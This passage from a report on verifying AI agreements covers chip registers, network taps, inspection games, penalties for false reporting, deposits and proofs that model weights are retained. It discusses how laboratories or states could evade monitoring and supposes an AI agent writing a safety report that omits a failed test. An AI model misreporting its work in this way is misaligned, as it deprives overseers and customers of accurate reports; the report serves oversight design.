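A fixed limit of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP will also permit more capable models every year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Each time the Verifier halves the limit to keep up, the number of inspections roughly doubles. However, Shavit assumes that training uses a chip's full speed. A run that falls short of this needs more chips, which makes it easier for the Verifier to find.

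The design requires some security features that are already common, such as a start-up check that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. The logging firmware is the main thing missing. It would have to find the weights in memory, which is difficult because every training program arranges memory differently. The chip must also prevent anyone from reinstalling older firmware that lacks logging.

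AI chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish that work from AI training. Until there is one, some chips have to remain exempt, and an owner could secretly train a model on those. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, and many of them lack the necessary security features. It may be impossible to add these features later, or even to find the chips.

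### Keeping a register of chips

Inspectors can select only registered chips, so no number of inspections would find unregistered ones. In the example above, 314 unregistered H100s would be enough for the secret run. If training used the chips at 40% of their full speed, the run would need 785, which is still less than 1% of the owner's stock. The 10,000 unexplained chips in the earlier example could finish it in 12 days at full speed. Very large runs are much harder to hide. The largest run in Shavit's table, at 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would occupy about 412,000 H100s for a year at full speed.

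Shavit would start the register at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind needed for efficient training. An international group of governments would monitor production, for example with cameras on key machines, and follow the chips through cutting and packaging to their first owner. If any disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would have to report resales and damaged chips, and the random inspections would test whether the register was still correct.

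*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools for use on AI. One is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear site reports all its material and the agency compares the list with what its inspectors find.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips in January. During the year it buys 20,000, sells 3,000 and scraps 1,000, so it should have 116,000 in December. If inspectors count only 115,600, the missing 400 could have carried out the year-long run in Shavit's example.

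Krawec rates hardware inventories as having low feasibility because no international body has the authority to demand them. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating. A public database of news, patents, shipping records and other open sources, which researchers could build without anyone's permission, gets the highest. These ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easy the tools are to introduce. The two easier tools would reveal little about a secret project, since a company would leave it out of its voluntary reports and try to keep it out of the news.

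Counting chips at known sites could start much sooner than tracking them from the factory. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 post by a research institute that fears advanced AI will cause human extinction, outlines a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. It concludes that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately if governments gave them access.

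Inspectors could also estimate a chip's location by timing how long it takes to reply to a message from a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the position. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. However, MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and have another machine answer from the expected place. Location checks therefore need better protection against tampering than current chips have.

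### Watching power and network traffic

A laboratory could also register all its chips but use some for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from hidden data centres. They propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on technology: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters.

Sensors can help find undeclared computing because computing uses electricity. Suppose the power readings at a site indicate that its chips did 100 units of work in a month, but replaying samples of the declared jobs shows that those jobs account for only 80. The laboratory then has to explain the other 20. It might say, truthfully or not, that its software was inefficient. To judge this, the Verifier has to know how much computing and power each job would need if it were run efficiently, and Baker and colleagues list that as an unsolved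 research problem.

Scher and Thiergart also considered identifying training by its pattern of power use and network traffic. Large training runs need fast connections between groups of chips, so limiting the speed of those connections would make such runs harder. These methods might detect a careless violator, but MIRI acknowledges that they are hard to make reliable against someone trying to fool them, for example by dividing the training among many smaller sites.

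A network tap gives more specific evidence because it copies the data that machines send one another. Harack and colleagues propose using taps to make commitments to all the traffic in a data centre. The system could work like this:

1. Inspectors install taps on every cable that leaves a group of chips, and check that no other connection exists.
2. The taps hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the Verifier. The laboratory keeps the data.
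3. The Verifier later picks some stretches of traffic at random.
4. The laboratory supplies the data for those stretches to a secure site, which compares it with the hashes and replays the declared jobs to see whether they would have produced it.

The traffic from a secret training run would not match any declared job. But a tap doesn't record work that stays inside a group of chips, so each group must be too small to do anything the agreement forbids. For large training runs, the taps would have to handle the enormous amounts of data that chips exchange at every step, or record a random sample of it. The zero-knowledge protocol for training described earlier relies on a similar device to show that the recorded run took place.

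Estimates of how soon taps could be ready differ. Harack and colleagues think verification hardware outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. Baker and colleagues expect violators could get around both kinds of technology until research makes substantial progress. They say the software for analysing the traffic is one of the unsolved problems, and the strongest taps would require redesigned hardware next to the chips. The estimate of several months is therefore a best case, and Harack and colleagues also say the cost and time of using taps on a large scale are uncertain.

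### A place to check the evidence

Shavit's design and the network taps both need a computing site where neither side can see the other's secrets or falsify the result. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the states build, maintain and guard together. They recommend research on a roadmap for one, so inspectors couldn't use such a centre today.

The states could reduce the trust this requires by each bringing their own computers. Both sets of machines would run the same check, isolated from the outside world, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building. If the results disagreed, the states would know that one set of machines was faulty or rigged. Neither state would have to trust the other's chips to compute the right answer, but both would still have to make sure that no secrets could leak out.

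### People who know about the project

A hidden data centre has no taps or meters, and its chips may not be in the register, but people still have to build and run it. Baker and colleagues' other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These need no new technology, so they are the closest to being ready.

A forbidden project is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose 50 people know, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With ten people, it falls to about 18%.

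Nobody knows the real probabilities, and people on the same project don't decide independently. A government can choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talks. A project that used AI agents for much of its engineering would also need fewer people. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear. They also discuss how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, which matters when the violator is a government. The usefulness of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie, and Baker and colleagues warn that better lie detectors could be abused.

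Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites in another state without its permission. Satellite images may show a large building and its power supply, but not what the chips inside are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that such methods can deter states from leaving sites out of their declarations, but can't by themselves verify compliance with rules on AI. They would use evidence from staff alongside technical checks, but wouldn't make an agreement depend on it.

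Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses. This is a good reason to combine them at a known data centre, but a weaker one at a hidden site, where chip logs, taps and meters would all fail because no inspector would know where to go. To find the site, inspectors would need to notice that chips are missing, receive intelligence or hear from someone willing to talk.

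| Method | What could work now | What needs more time | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip logs and random inspections | Trial inspections, and voluntary publication of hashed transcripts | Logging firmware on most chips | Small runs, and work on exempt or unregistered chips |
| Chip register | Counts at known sites, if governments allow them | Tracking from the factory and secure location checks | Chips sold before tracking began, or made in secret |
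| Power meters | Measuring a site's total use | Reliable estimates of what each job should need | Secret jobs passed off as inefficiency |
| Network taps | Trials with existing network equipment | Analysis that withstands deliberate deception | Work inside a group of chips, and untapped sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Reporting programmes and agreed interviews | Protection from a hostile state | Projects with a few loyal staff |
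| Intelligence and public sources | Satellite images and databases | Better coverage | What the chips inside a building compute |

### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The White House said the two countries would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Both governments' descriptions of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mention an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but no inspections, chip counts or other verification.

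On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

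Such a dialogue could reduce misunderstandings, but it would not uncover a secret project. A country would share test results only for models it admits to having, and use the incident channel only when it chose to. Arms control agreements have gone further when both sides wanted them to. Russia, for instance, allowed random US inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

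MIRI wants governments to be able to verify an agreement to halt or limit AI development, and calls for research on verification tools before anyone needs them. A slower pace of development would be harder to verify than a fixed limit on computing. Developers could stay under the limit and still make progress through better algorithms, which counting chips doesn't detect. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to compensate, and each reduction would require more inspections.

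Lack of verification can also prevent an agreement. According to Harack and colleagues, states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades solving the problem of how to verify it. The researchers judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The published descriptions of the September agreement don't include a commitment by either country to do that work.

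## When do penalties make honest reporting pay?

Catching a false report deters a laboratory only if the laboratory expects to lose more from being caught than it gains from getting away with it. Let g be the gain from an undetected lie, p the probability that the Verifier detects the lie, and F the penalty. If the laboratory loses the gain when the Verifier catches it, a lie is worth (1 − p)g − pF on average. Honesty is worth nothing extra, so lying doesn't pay if

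F ≥ g(1 − p)/p.

Suppose the laboratory would gain $10 million by hiding M's failed February tests. If the Verifier has a 90% chance of finding out, a penalty of about 0.11 times the gain, or $1.1 million, is enough. At 50%, the penalty has to equal the gain. At 10%, it has to be nine times the gain, or $90 million, and at 1%, 99 times the gain, or $990 million.

A laboratory may also keep the gain after the Verifier catches it, for instance because customers have already switched to M from a rival. The condition then becomes F ≥ g/p. This makes little difference when detection is unlikely. The minimum penalty rises only from $90 million to $100 million if the chance of detection is 10%, but it rises tenfold, from $1.1 million to $11.1 million, if the chance is 90%.

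*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this second condition to India's data protection law. In its illustration, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year. The maximum fine is 2.5 billion rupees, and the company would lose another billion from reputational damage. With a 15% chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes, breaking the rules costs 525 million rupees on average, so the company complies. It would comply at any probability above 2.9%. The book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

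That conclusion depends on the regulator imposing the maximum fine. If the fine and the damage to reputation were a tenth as large, the company would comply only if the probability were above 29%, so at 15% it would break the rules.

The company being checked can also influence p. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) analyses a vendor that controls how much outsiders can audit, and customers who monitor less because they can't easily switch vendors. Penalties that depend on evidence then give the vendor too little reason to reduce harm. The paper recommends audit rights that don't depend on the vendor, and liability linked to the harm itself, which still has an effect when ordinary detection is weak.

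### When the test accuses honest laboratories

Most of the tests in this report sometimes flag an honest Prover. If f is the probability of wrongful punishment, honesty costs fF on average, and lying is worth (1 − p)g − pF as before. Honesty pays if

(p − f)F ≥ (1 − p)g.

A penalty deters lying only to the extent that p, the chance of catching a lie, exceeds f, the chance of falsely accusing an honest laboratory. If a caught laboratory also forfeits what it gained by lying, the penalty must be at least nine times that gain when p is 10% and f is zero. If f is 5%, the penalty must be at least 18 times the gain, and an honest laboratory would pay 90% of the gain on average in undeserved penalties. Some laboratories might prefer to avoid the scheme.

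If p and f are equal, no penalty based on the test alone works, because it would cost honest and dishonest providers the same on average. That was roughly the case when Cai and colleagues tested text from a provider that used a compressed model for a fifth of its answers.

Making a test stricter raises both p and f, as Choi and colleagues point out for the tolerance in replay. Adding a second test can reduce wrongful punishment. Suppose each test catches 90% of liars and wrongly flags 5% of honest laboratories, and the Verifier punishes only when two independent tests both flag a laboratory. The chance of catching a liar falls to 81%, and the chance of punishing an honest laboratory falls to 0.25%. The minimum penalty doubles from 0.12g to 0.24g, but the expected penalty for an honest laboratory falls to a tenth of its previous level. This works only if the tests' errors are independent,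 and a chip that always rounds differently would make an honest laboratory fail both tests.

### Why a higher fine can mean fewer inspections

So far p has been fixed, but a Verifier that pays for inspections will adjust how often it inspects. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argues that ignoring this leads to wrong conclusions about fines. He calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating a rational opponent as part of nature, like the weather.

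His main example is a driver deciding whether to speed and police deciding whether to patrol. The same reasoning applies to the laboratory and its Verifier. Suppose a lie earns the laboratory $10 million if nobody inspects and costs it a $10 million fine if somebody does. An inspection costs the Verifier $1 million and always exposes a lie, while an undetected lie does $20 million of damage. In millions of dollars, the results are:

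| | Verifier inspects | Verifier doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory lies | Laboratory −10, Verifier −1 | Laboratory +10, Verifier −20 |
| Laboratory is honest | Laboratory 0, Verifier −1 | Laboratory 0, Verifier 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the Verifier always inspects, the laboratory is honest, and inspections become a waste of money. If the Verifier therefore stops, the laboratory lies, and inspections are worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

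- The laboratory is indifferent when the Verifier inspects with probability g/(g + F), which is 10/(10 + 10), or 50%.
- The Verifier is indifferent when the laboratory lies with probability c/d, where c is the cost of an inspection and d the damage from an undetected lie. This is 1/20, or 5%.

The fine F affects only the first of these probabilities. If the legislature raises the fine to $90 million, the Verifier inspects 10% of the time instead of 50%, but the laboratory still lies 5% of the time. More lies escape detection because 90% of them go uninspected, up from 50%.

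Tsebelis extends the result to regulated industries and to opponents who can choose among several violations. He also shows that the players needn't be perfectly rational, since people who gradually shift towards whatever has worked better reach the same probabilities. His empirical support is weaker. He cites a 1978 review that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime, but that doesn't show that penalties have no effect.

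Reducing lying in this model requires changing the Verifier's payoffs, for example by making inspections cheaper or by letting the Verifier keep the fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI operators have removed people's data from trained models, counts fines as income for the regulator. In the example above, letting the Verifier keep the fine changes the rate of lying to c/(d + F), which is 3.3% with the $10 million fine and 0.9% with the $90 million fine. Higher fines would therefore deter lying again. But a Verifier that keeps the fines also has a reason to accuse honest laboratories.

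### Announcing the inspection rate

The standard reply to Tsebelis is that a Verifier can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, calls this inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler.

Suppose the Verifier announces that it will inspect 11% of reports and can't change its mind. With the $90 million fine, a lie loses the laboratory an average of $1 million (0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 90 = −1), so the laboratory always reports honestly. Inspections cost the Verifier an average of $110,000 per report. With the $10 million fine, the Verifier would have to inspect just over half of the reports, at an average cost of more than $500,000 per report. In the equilibrium without a fixed rate, the Verifier loses an average of $1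 million per report under either fine. Fixing the rate therefore makes a higher fine useful again, because honesty becomes cheaper to enforce as the fine rises.

Tsebelis claimed that his result also holds when one side moves first. He argued that if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop speeding and the police would then cut their patrols. This argument holds only if the police are free to cut them. Von Stengel accepts that an inspector can lead only with real power to commit to inspecting, because an inspector who expects honesty would otherwise prefer not to inspect.

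He suggests a roulette wheel or other random device whose probability outsiders can verify. For M, the laboratory could publish the Merkle root of each month's records. The next day, a public source of random numbers would decide whether the Verifier has to inspect. Anyone could see whether the Verifier skipped a required inspection. The Verifier also needs a budget it can't lose in a quiet year, which is harder to arrange than the random number.

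A fixed number of inspections is less effective than a fixed rate, because the laboratory can count them. Von Stengel calculates the best schedule for an inspector with fewer inspections than periods. With one inspection in four quarters and a penalty equal to the gain from a successful lie, the inspector should choose each of the first three quarters with probability 20% and the last with probability 40%. The laboratory reports honestly until the inspector has visited and then lies in the remaining quarters, so there is a 60% chance that it can lie in at least one quarter without risk of inspection. Drawing a new random number each quarter to decide whether to inspect avoids this problem, because a visit in January then doesn't make one in April less likely.

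In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an inspector who announces a plausible procedure in advance can expect legal behaviour even when inspections sometimes raise false alarms.

### Deposits and disputes over a single step

A fine deters only if the liar can pay it. A start-up with $5 million in assets would lose no more from a $90 million fine than from a $5 million one, and a provider in another country may never pay. Some systems therefore require the Prover to put down a deposit, which it forfeits if somebody proves that it lied.

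The deposit has to satisfy the same condition as F. If a lie would earn $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the deposit must be $9 million. At an interest rate of 5%, keeping that sum locked up costs the Prover $450,000 a year even if it never lies. The deposit also has to cover everything the Prover could gain before anyone notices, because a Prover with a $9 million deposit might falsify a thousand results at once and forfeit the deposit only once.

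To take a deposit fairly, someone has to decide who is right without repeating the whole computation. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, describe a system that does this for answers from AI models. A provider posts a result and a deposit, and the system accepts the result unless a challenger, who also posts a deposit, objects within a set period. If there is an objection, both sides run a search that halves the disputed part of the computation in each round:

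1. The two sides agree on the starting state but not on the final one. Each state is the content of the computer's memory, represented by a Merkle root.
2. The challenger states what the memory should contain at the midpoint.
3. If the provider agrees, the error must lie in the second half. If it disagrees, the first half contains a disputed step.
4. They repeat this with the disputed half until one step is left.
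5. A program on a blockchain carries out that step, and the side that was wrong loses its deposit.

For example, a computation starts with 3, adds 2, multiplies by 4, subtracts 5 and doubles the result. The correct values are 5, 20, 15 and 30, but the provider claims 5, 20, 16 and 32. Both sides agree on 20 at the midpoint, so the error is in the last two steps. They disagree on the next value, so the referee only has to subtract 5 from 20. Checking one step is enough because both sides agree on everything before the first difference, so whoever got that step wrong is responsible for the false result (*Game of Coding*, 2026). Finding that step in a computation with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

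The method works only if the same computation always gives the same result on different computers, since otherwise an honest provider could lose its deposit over a rounding difference. To ensure this, Conway and colleagues use whole-number arithmetic and software that calculates decimals identically on every machine. They report running a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA language model on an ordinary PC with 32 gigabytes of memory. They acknowledge that the system may be less secure than zero-knowledge proofs because it relies on economic incentives instead of cryptography.

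*Verde* (2025) adapts the search to large neural networks and also covers training. The search ends at a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, which takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The RepOps library makes these operations give bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. At least two servers have to run the same program, so total computing at least doubles, but it stays below ten times the original.

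Both systems need a challenger who can run the model. That is easy for an open model, but customers couldn't challenge M's answers without its weights. A regulator with access to the weights could challenge them instead, and the search would then save a court or another referee from rerunning M.

### Who checks if nobody cheats?

Conway and colleagues guarantee a correct result as long as at least one honest challenger is checking. But if the deposits deter everyone from lying, challengers win nothing and still pay for computing. They may then stop checking, which makes lying profitable again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma, and it is a version of the inspection game in which the inspectors are volunteers.

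Suppose checking one result costs $1 and a volunteer challenger who exposes a lie receives $1,000 from the forfeited deposit. Checking pays only if at least one result in 1,000 is false, so challengers won't push the rate of lying below 0.1% for long. Adding challengers can make this worse. If 20 of them check every result and only the first to object gets the reward, each is rewarded for about one in 20 of the lies they find, and checking pays only if at least 2% of results are false.

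As a remedy, the system's operator can plant false results and pay a reward for each one a challenger finds. If one result in 500 is planted and the reward is $1,000, a lone challenger earns an average of $2 for each check, which costs $1, even when every provider is honest. The operator has to correct the planted results before anyone relies on them, and challengers must not be able to recognise them.

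The other remedy is to pay for checks regardless of what they find, as a regulator does with salaried inspectors. This costs money every year, even if the scheme works and the checks find no false reports. Without that spending, the deposit deters false reporting only if a challenger happens to check the report before the challenge period ends.

### What the law charges for a false report

Legislators have set maximum penalties for misreporting that differ enormously. The table shows the largest gain that each would deter if the chance of detection were 10%. Solving the first condition for g gives

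g ≤ pF/(1 − p),

which is one ninth of the penalty. The table assumes a hypothetical laboratory with annual turnover of $30 billion and a regulator that imposes the maximum.

| Law | What it covers | Maximum penalty | Largest gain deterred at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to national authorities, or to the bodies that certify high-risk systems | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $33 million |
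| EU AI Act, Article 101 | The same kinds of false reply to the European Commission by providers of general-purpose models, among other violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $100 million |
| California, SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements by large developers about catastrophic risk or about following their own safety framework, among other violations | $1 million per violation | $111,000 |
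| New York, RAISE Act | False statements and missing reports by large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $111,000, then $333,000 |

A 3% fine thus deters a gain of up to 0.33% of turnover. A $1 million fine deters a gain of up to about $111,000, which this laboratory takes in every two minutes. California can punish each violation separately, so a false claim repeated in several documents might bring a larger total fine. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects developers who make honest mistakes and keeps f low, but a dishonest developer could also try to claim the exemption.

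The European fines are large enough to matter to the biggest companies, but both provisions concern replies to official requests. They cover a misleading answer about how often a laboratory tested M only if a regulator has asked. Article 101 also allows the Commission to fine a provider that refuses access to a model for evaluation. Without that power, a laboratory with something to hide could refuse access instead of lying.

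The Commission has been able to impose fines under Article 101 since 2 August 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which could do more to encourage honest reporting than a modest increase in fines. If an audit raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, a $1 million penalty would deter misreporting that gains a developer up to $1 million, instead of up to $111,000. How much audits improve detection depends on what the auditors may inspect and whether they risk losing business by displeasing the developers who pay them.

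Under section 1001 of the US criminal code, knowingly telling a federal agency a material falsehood is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Prison deters differently from a fine because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require AI developers to take part in a federal testing programme and supply information on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. A developer fined for every day of a year-long deception would owe at least $365 million.

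These penalties work within a country's borders. Shavit notes that regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties on companies and require them to keep records, but a government that deceives another government faces no such regulator. Its penalty is whatever the other government can do in response, such as leaving the agreement. If the deceiving government expects the agreement to collapse anyway, F is close to zero.

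### A promise without a fine

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

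In the first condition, the accord could raise p without raising F. An external auditor might discover that a laboratory had hidden a failed test, but the accord sets no fine for hiding it. The laboratory would risk its reputation and any penalties under other laws. For a company that sells mainly to cautious businesses, the damage to its reputation might cost more than California's fine. But reputational damage is a poor substitute for a fine when the gain from hiding a failed test is large, since customers may never hear of the auditor's findings or may have no better supplier.

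A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that falsely advertised independent audits could face FTC action for the false claim, even though it had no obligation to be audited.

### Who pays when an AI agent misreports?

Suppose M, working as an agent, writes the laboratory's monthly safety report and leaves out a failed test that no employee knew about. M has no money, so a person or company would have to pay any fine. That could be the laboratory that trained M, the business that uses it, or the supplier of the harness that keeps its records.

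Courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that the software itself is responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, similarly bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

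Misreporting is harder to deal with than refunds because many penalties depend on what somebody knew. Section 1001 applies only to people who lie knowingly, and nobody at the laboratory did. Article 101 also covers negligence, so the Commission could ask whether the laboratory should have checked M's report. A law that punished only deliberate lies would reward companies for letting agents write their reports and not reading them closely.

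Making the operator pay for every false report, even if nobody knew it was false, removes that reward but raises f. A harness can lose records by accident, so an operator could pay repeatedly for a supplier's bug. This is acceptable if the operator can prevent the errors at reasonable cost, for example by keeping a second record outside the harness, or can recover the money from the supplier. A deposit from the operator would also let the agent's customers collect without first proving who was at fault.

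Developers can also penalise misreporting during training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one model to solve programming problems and another to audit its answers. In their basic model, as in Tsebelis's, a larger penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium rate of audits but doesn't change the solver's behaviour, which depends on the auditor's rewards and costs.

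Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a third program that monitors how the two models behave and keeps adjusting the rewards, so that the solver remains accurate without constant audits. With Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, the method reduced false answers on programming tasks by as much as 52% compared with their best alternatives. On a separate programming benchmark, the reduction was 32% compared with training on a fixed right-or-wrong reward.

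Programming answers are easier to check than a safety report because a computer can run the code. A penalty in training also has no effect on a model after training ends. If M misreports in September, the laboratory can retrain it, but customers who relied on the report can recover their losses only from a company or its deposit.

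## What goes wrong when the verifier is late or offline?

A penalty for misreporting has no effect if the evidence disappears before anyone looks for it. A regulator may open a case two years after a safety test, or an inspector may work on an isolated network that can't reach the laboratory, the chip's manufacturer or a public log. Replay, attestation and deposits all weaken under these conditions, and most of the remedies must be set up in advance.

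### A hash without its data

Suppose the laboratory published a Merkle root of M's weights after every training step, and in 2028 a regulator asks to check step 73,500. The regulator has the root, but nobody can recover the weights from a hash. If the laboratory has deleted the weights for that step, the root proves only that the laboratory once hashed something.

Saving a model's weights at every training step takes a lot of storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one snapshot of a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 810 GB, at two bytes per parameter. A hundred steps take 81 TB, so a run of 100,000 steps would take 81,000 TB. The researchers propose a rolling window, in which the laboratory keeps the weights from the most recent steps and overwrites older ones. When the auditor challenges a step inside the window, the laboratory loads the saved weights and runs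 the model forward once.

Large training clusters can easily store the 81 TB needed for a 100-step window, but in an 80-day run those steps take less than two hours. A Verifier who sends a challenge after that is too late.

To let the Verifier choose from the whole run afterwards, the laboratory has to keep every snapshot or save checkpoints at intervals and replay the steps between them. An exact replay also needs the optimizer and data loader states, the random seeds, the arithmetic precision and the order of additions. If the optimizer keeps two running averages at four bytes per parameter each, they add 3.24 TB and bring a checkpoint to 4.05 TB.

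| Method, for 100,000 steps | Storage | Steps the Verifier can check later | Computing for one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from every step | 81,000 TB | All | One step |
| Rolling window of 100 steps | 81 TB | The last 100 | One step |
| Full checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 405 TB | All, if replay is exact | About 500 steps on average |

The $100 million run described earlier costs about $1,000 a step, so an average challenge with the widely spaced checkpoints costs about $500,000. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps reduces this to $50,000 but requires 4,050 TB of storage. The better choice depends on how many challenges the laboratory expects.

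Records of a model's answers also accumulate. *IMMACULATE* estimates one kilobyte per token for its audits. At that rate, a service producing a billion tokens a day would fill a terabyte a day. Keeping the records for six months, the minimum the EU AI Act sets for logs, would take about 180 TB.

A laboratory that has lied may prefer to destroy the data. If the fine for a false transcript is $90 million and the fine for a missing one is $1 million, it will delete the transcript and blame a failed disk. The penalty for missing data therefore has to be about as high as the penalty for a lie. That is harsh on a laboratory whose disk really failed, but it can reduce the risk by keeping a second copy. If each copy has a 1% chance of loss and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%.

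### Proving that old weights still exist

The Verifier wants to learn about a deletion before it needs the data. Ateniese and colleagues observe that a storage company may hide losses to protect its reputation, or delete data that customers rarely open so that it can resell the space. An AI laboratory has a further motive to delete a model, which is to prevent anyone from examining it.

*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) defines a proof of retrievability as a short proof that a user could get a whole file back from an archive. In the simplest version, the user hashes the file with a secret key before handing over the file, and keeps the key and the hash. Later she reveals the key and asks the archive for the hash, which it can't compute without the file. Each key works only once, and the archive has to read the entire file every time. At 10 GB per second, reading takes 81 seconds for one snapshot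 of the 405-billion-parameter model and about 94 days for 100,000 snapshots.

Their main scheme reads only a small part of the file. The user encrypts the file and hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the encrypted blocks. The archive can't tell which blocks are sentinels. To check the archive, the user names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values. If the archive has deleted a fifth of the file, it has probably lost about a fifth of the sentinels too, and asking for 20 of them has about a 99% chance of exposing the loss.

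Three damaged bits would probably escape this check, so the user also adds an error-correcting code, which lets her repair small amounts of damage. The encoded file is typically about 15% larger, so 810 GB becomes about 930 GB. The user has to choose the number of sentinels at the start, and that number limits how many checks she can run.

Ateniese and colleagues avoid that limit by attaching a tag to each block. The archive combines the requested blocks and their tags into one short answer, and the user can send as many challenges as she likes. As in their spot-check example, checking 460 random blocks has about a 99% chance of detecting the loss of 1% of the blocks, which is 8.1 GB of the 810 GB snapshot. If only 81 MB were missing, one such check would have about a 4.5% chance of detecting the loss, and a year of monthly checks about a 42% chance.

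A 2026 proposal would use these proofs for retired AI models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. A developer would register a fingerprint of each model when archiving it and regularly publish a proof that it still has the file. The proposal estimates that storing a model of several terabytes for thirty years would cost about $10,000, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle.

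The technique is harder to apply to AI developers than to storage companies, because the laboratory both owns the file and stores it. If the laboratory inserted the sentinels itself, it would know where they were and could delete everything else. If it had the secret key for the tags, it could make valid tags for invented blocks. So an auditor would have to prepare the file at the laboratory and leave with the key.

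A Merkle tree needs no secret key. The Verifier picks random blocks, and the laboratory returns them with their Merkle proofs. With 4 KB blocks, 460 challenges would reveal less than 2 MB of the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof could hide those blocks too. The laboratory could build the tree by itself, as long as it registered the root before the first challenge.

Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that an archive can pass the check and still refuse to hand over the file. If the laboratory does this when a court asks for M, the proof at least rules out the excuse that M no longer exists. Leaving a copy with a third party would protect against refusal too, but it would give thieves another place to steal M from.

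### Is the stored file the real model?

The proof shows only that the stored file matches the registered fingerprint, not what the file contains. The laboratory could register a file of zeros or a harmless model in place of M, store it, and pass every challenge for thirty years.

An auditor can close this gap on the day of registration by comparing the file with the one on the laboratory's servers. If the laboratory already published M's Merkle root for the safety test and used it in audits of the September answers, the archive should be registered under the same root. The comparison is easiest to arrange at release, because the laboratory may have shut down those servers by the time it retires M two years later.

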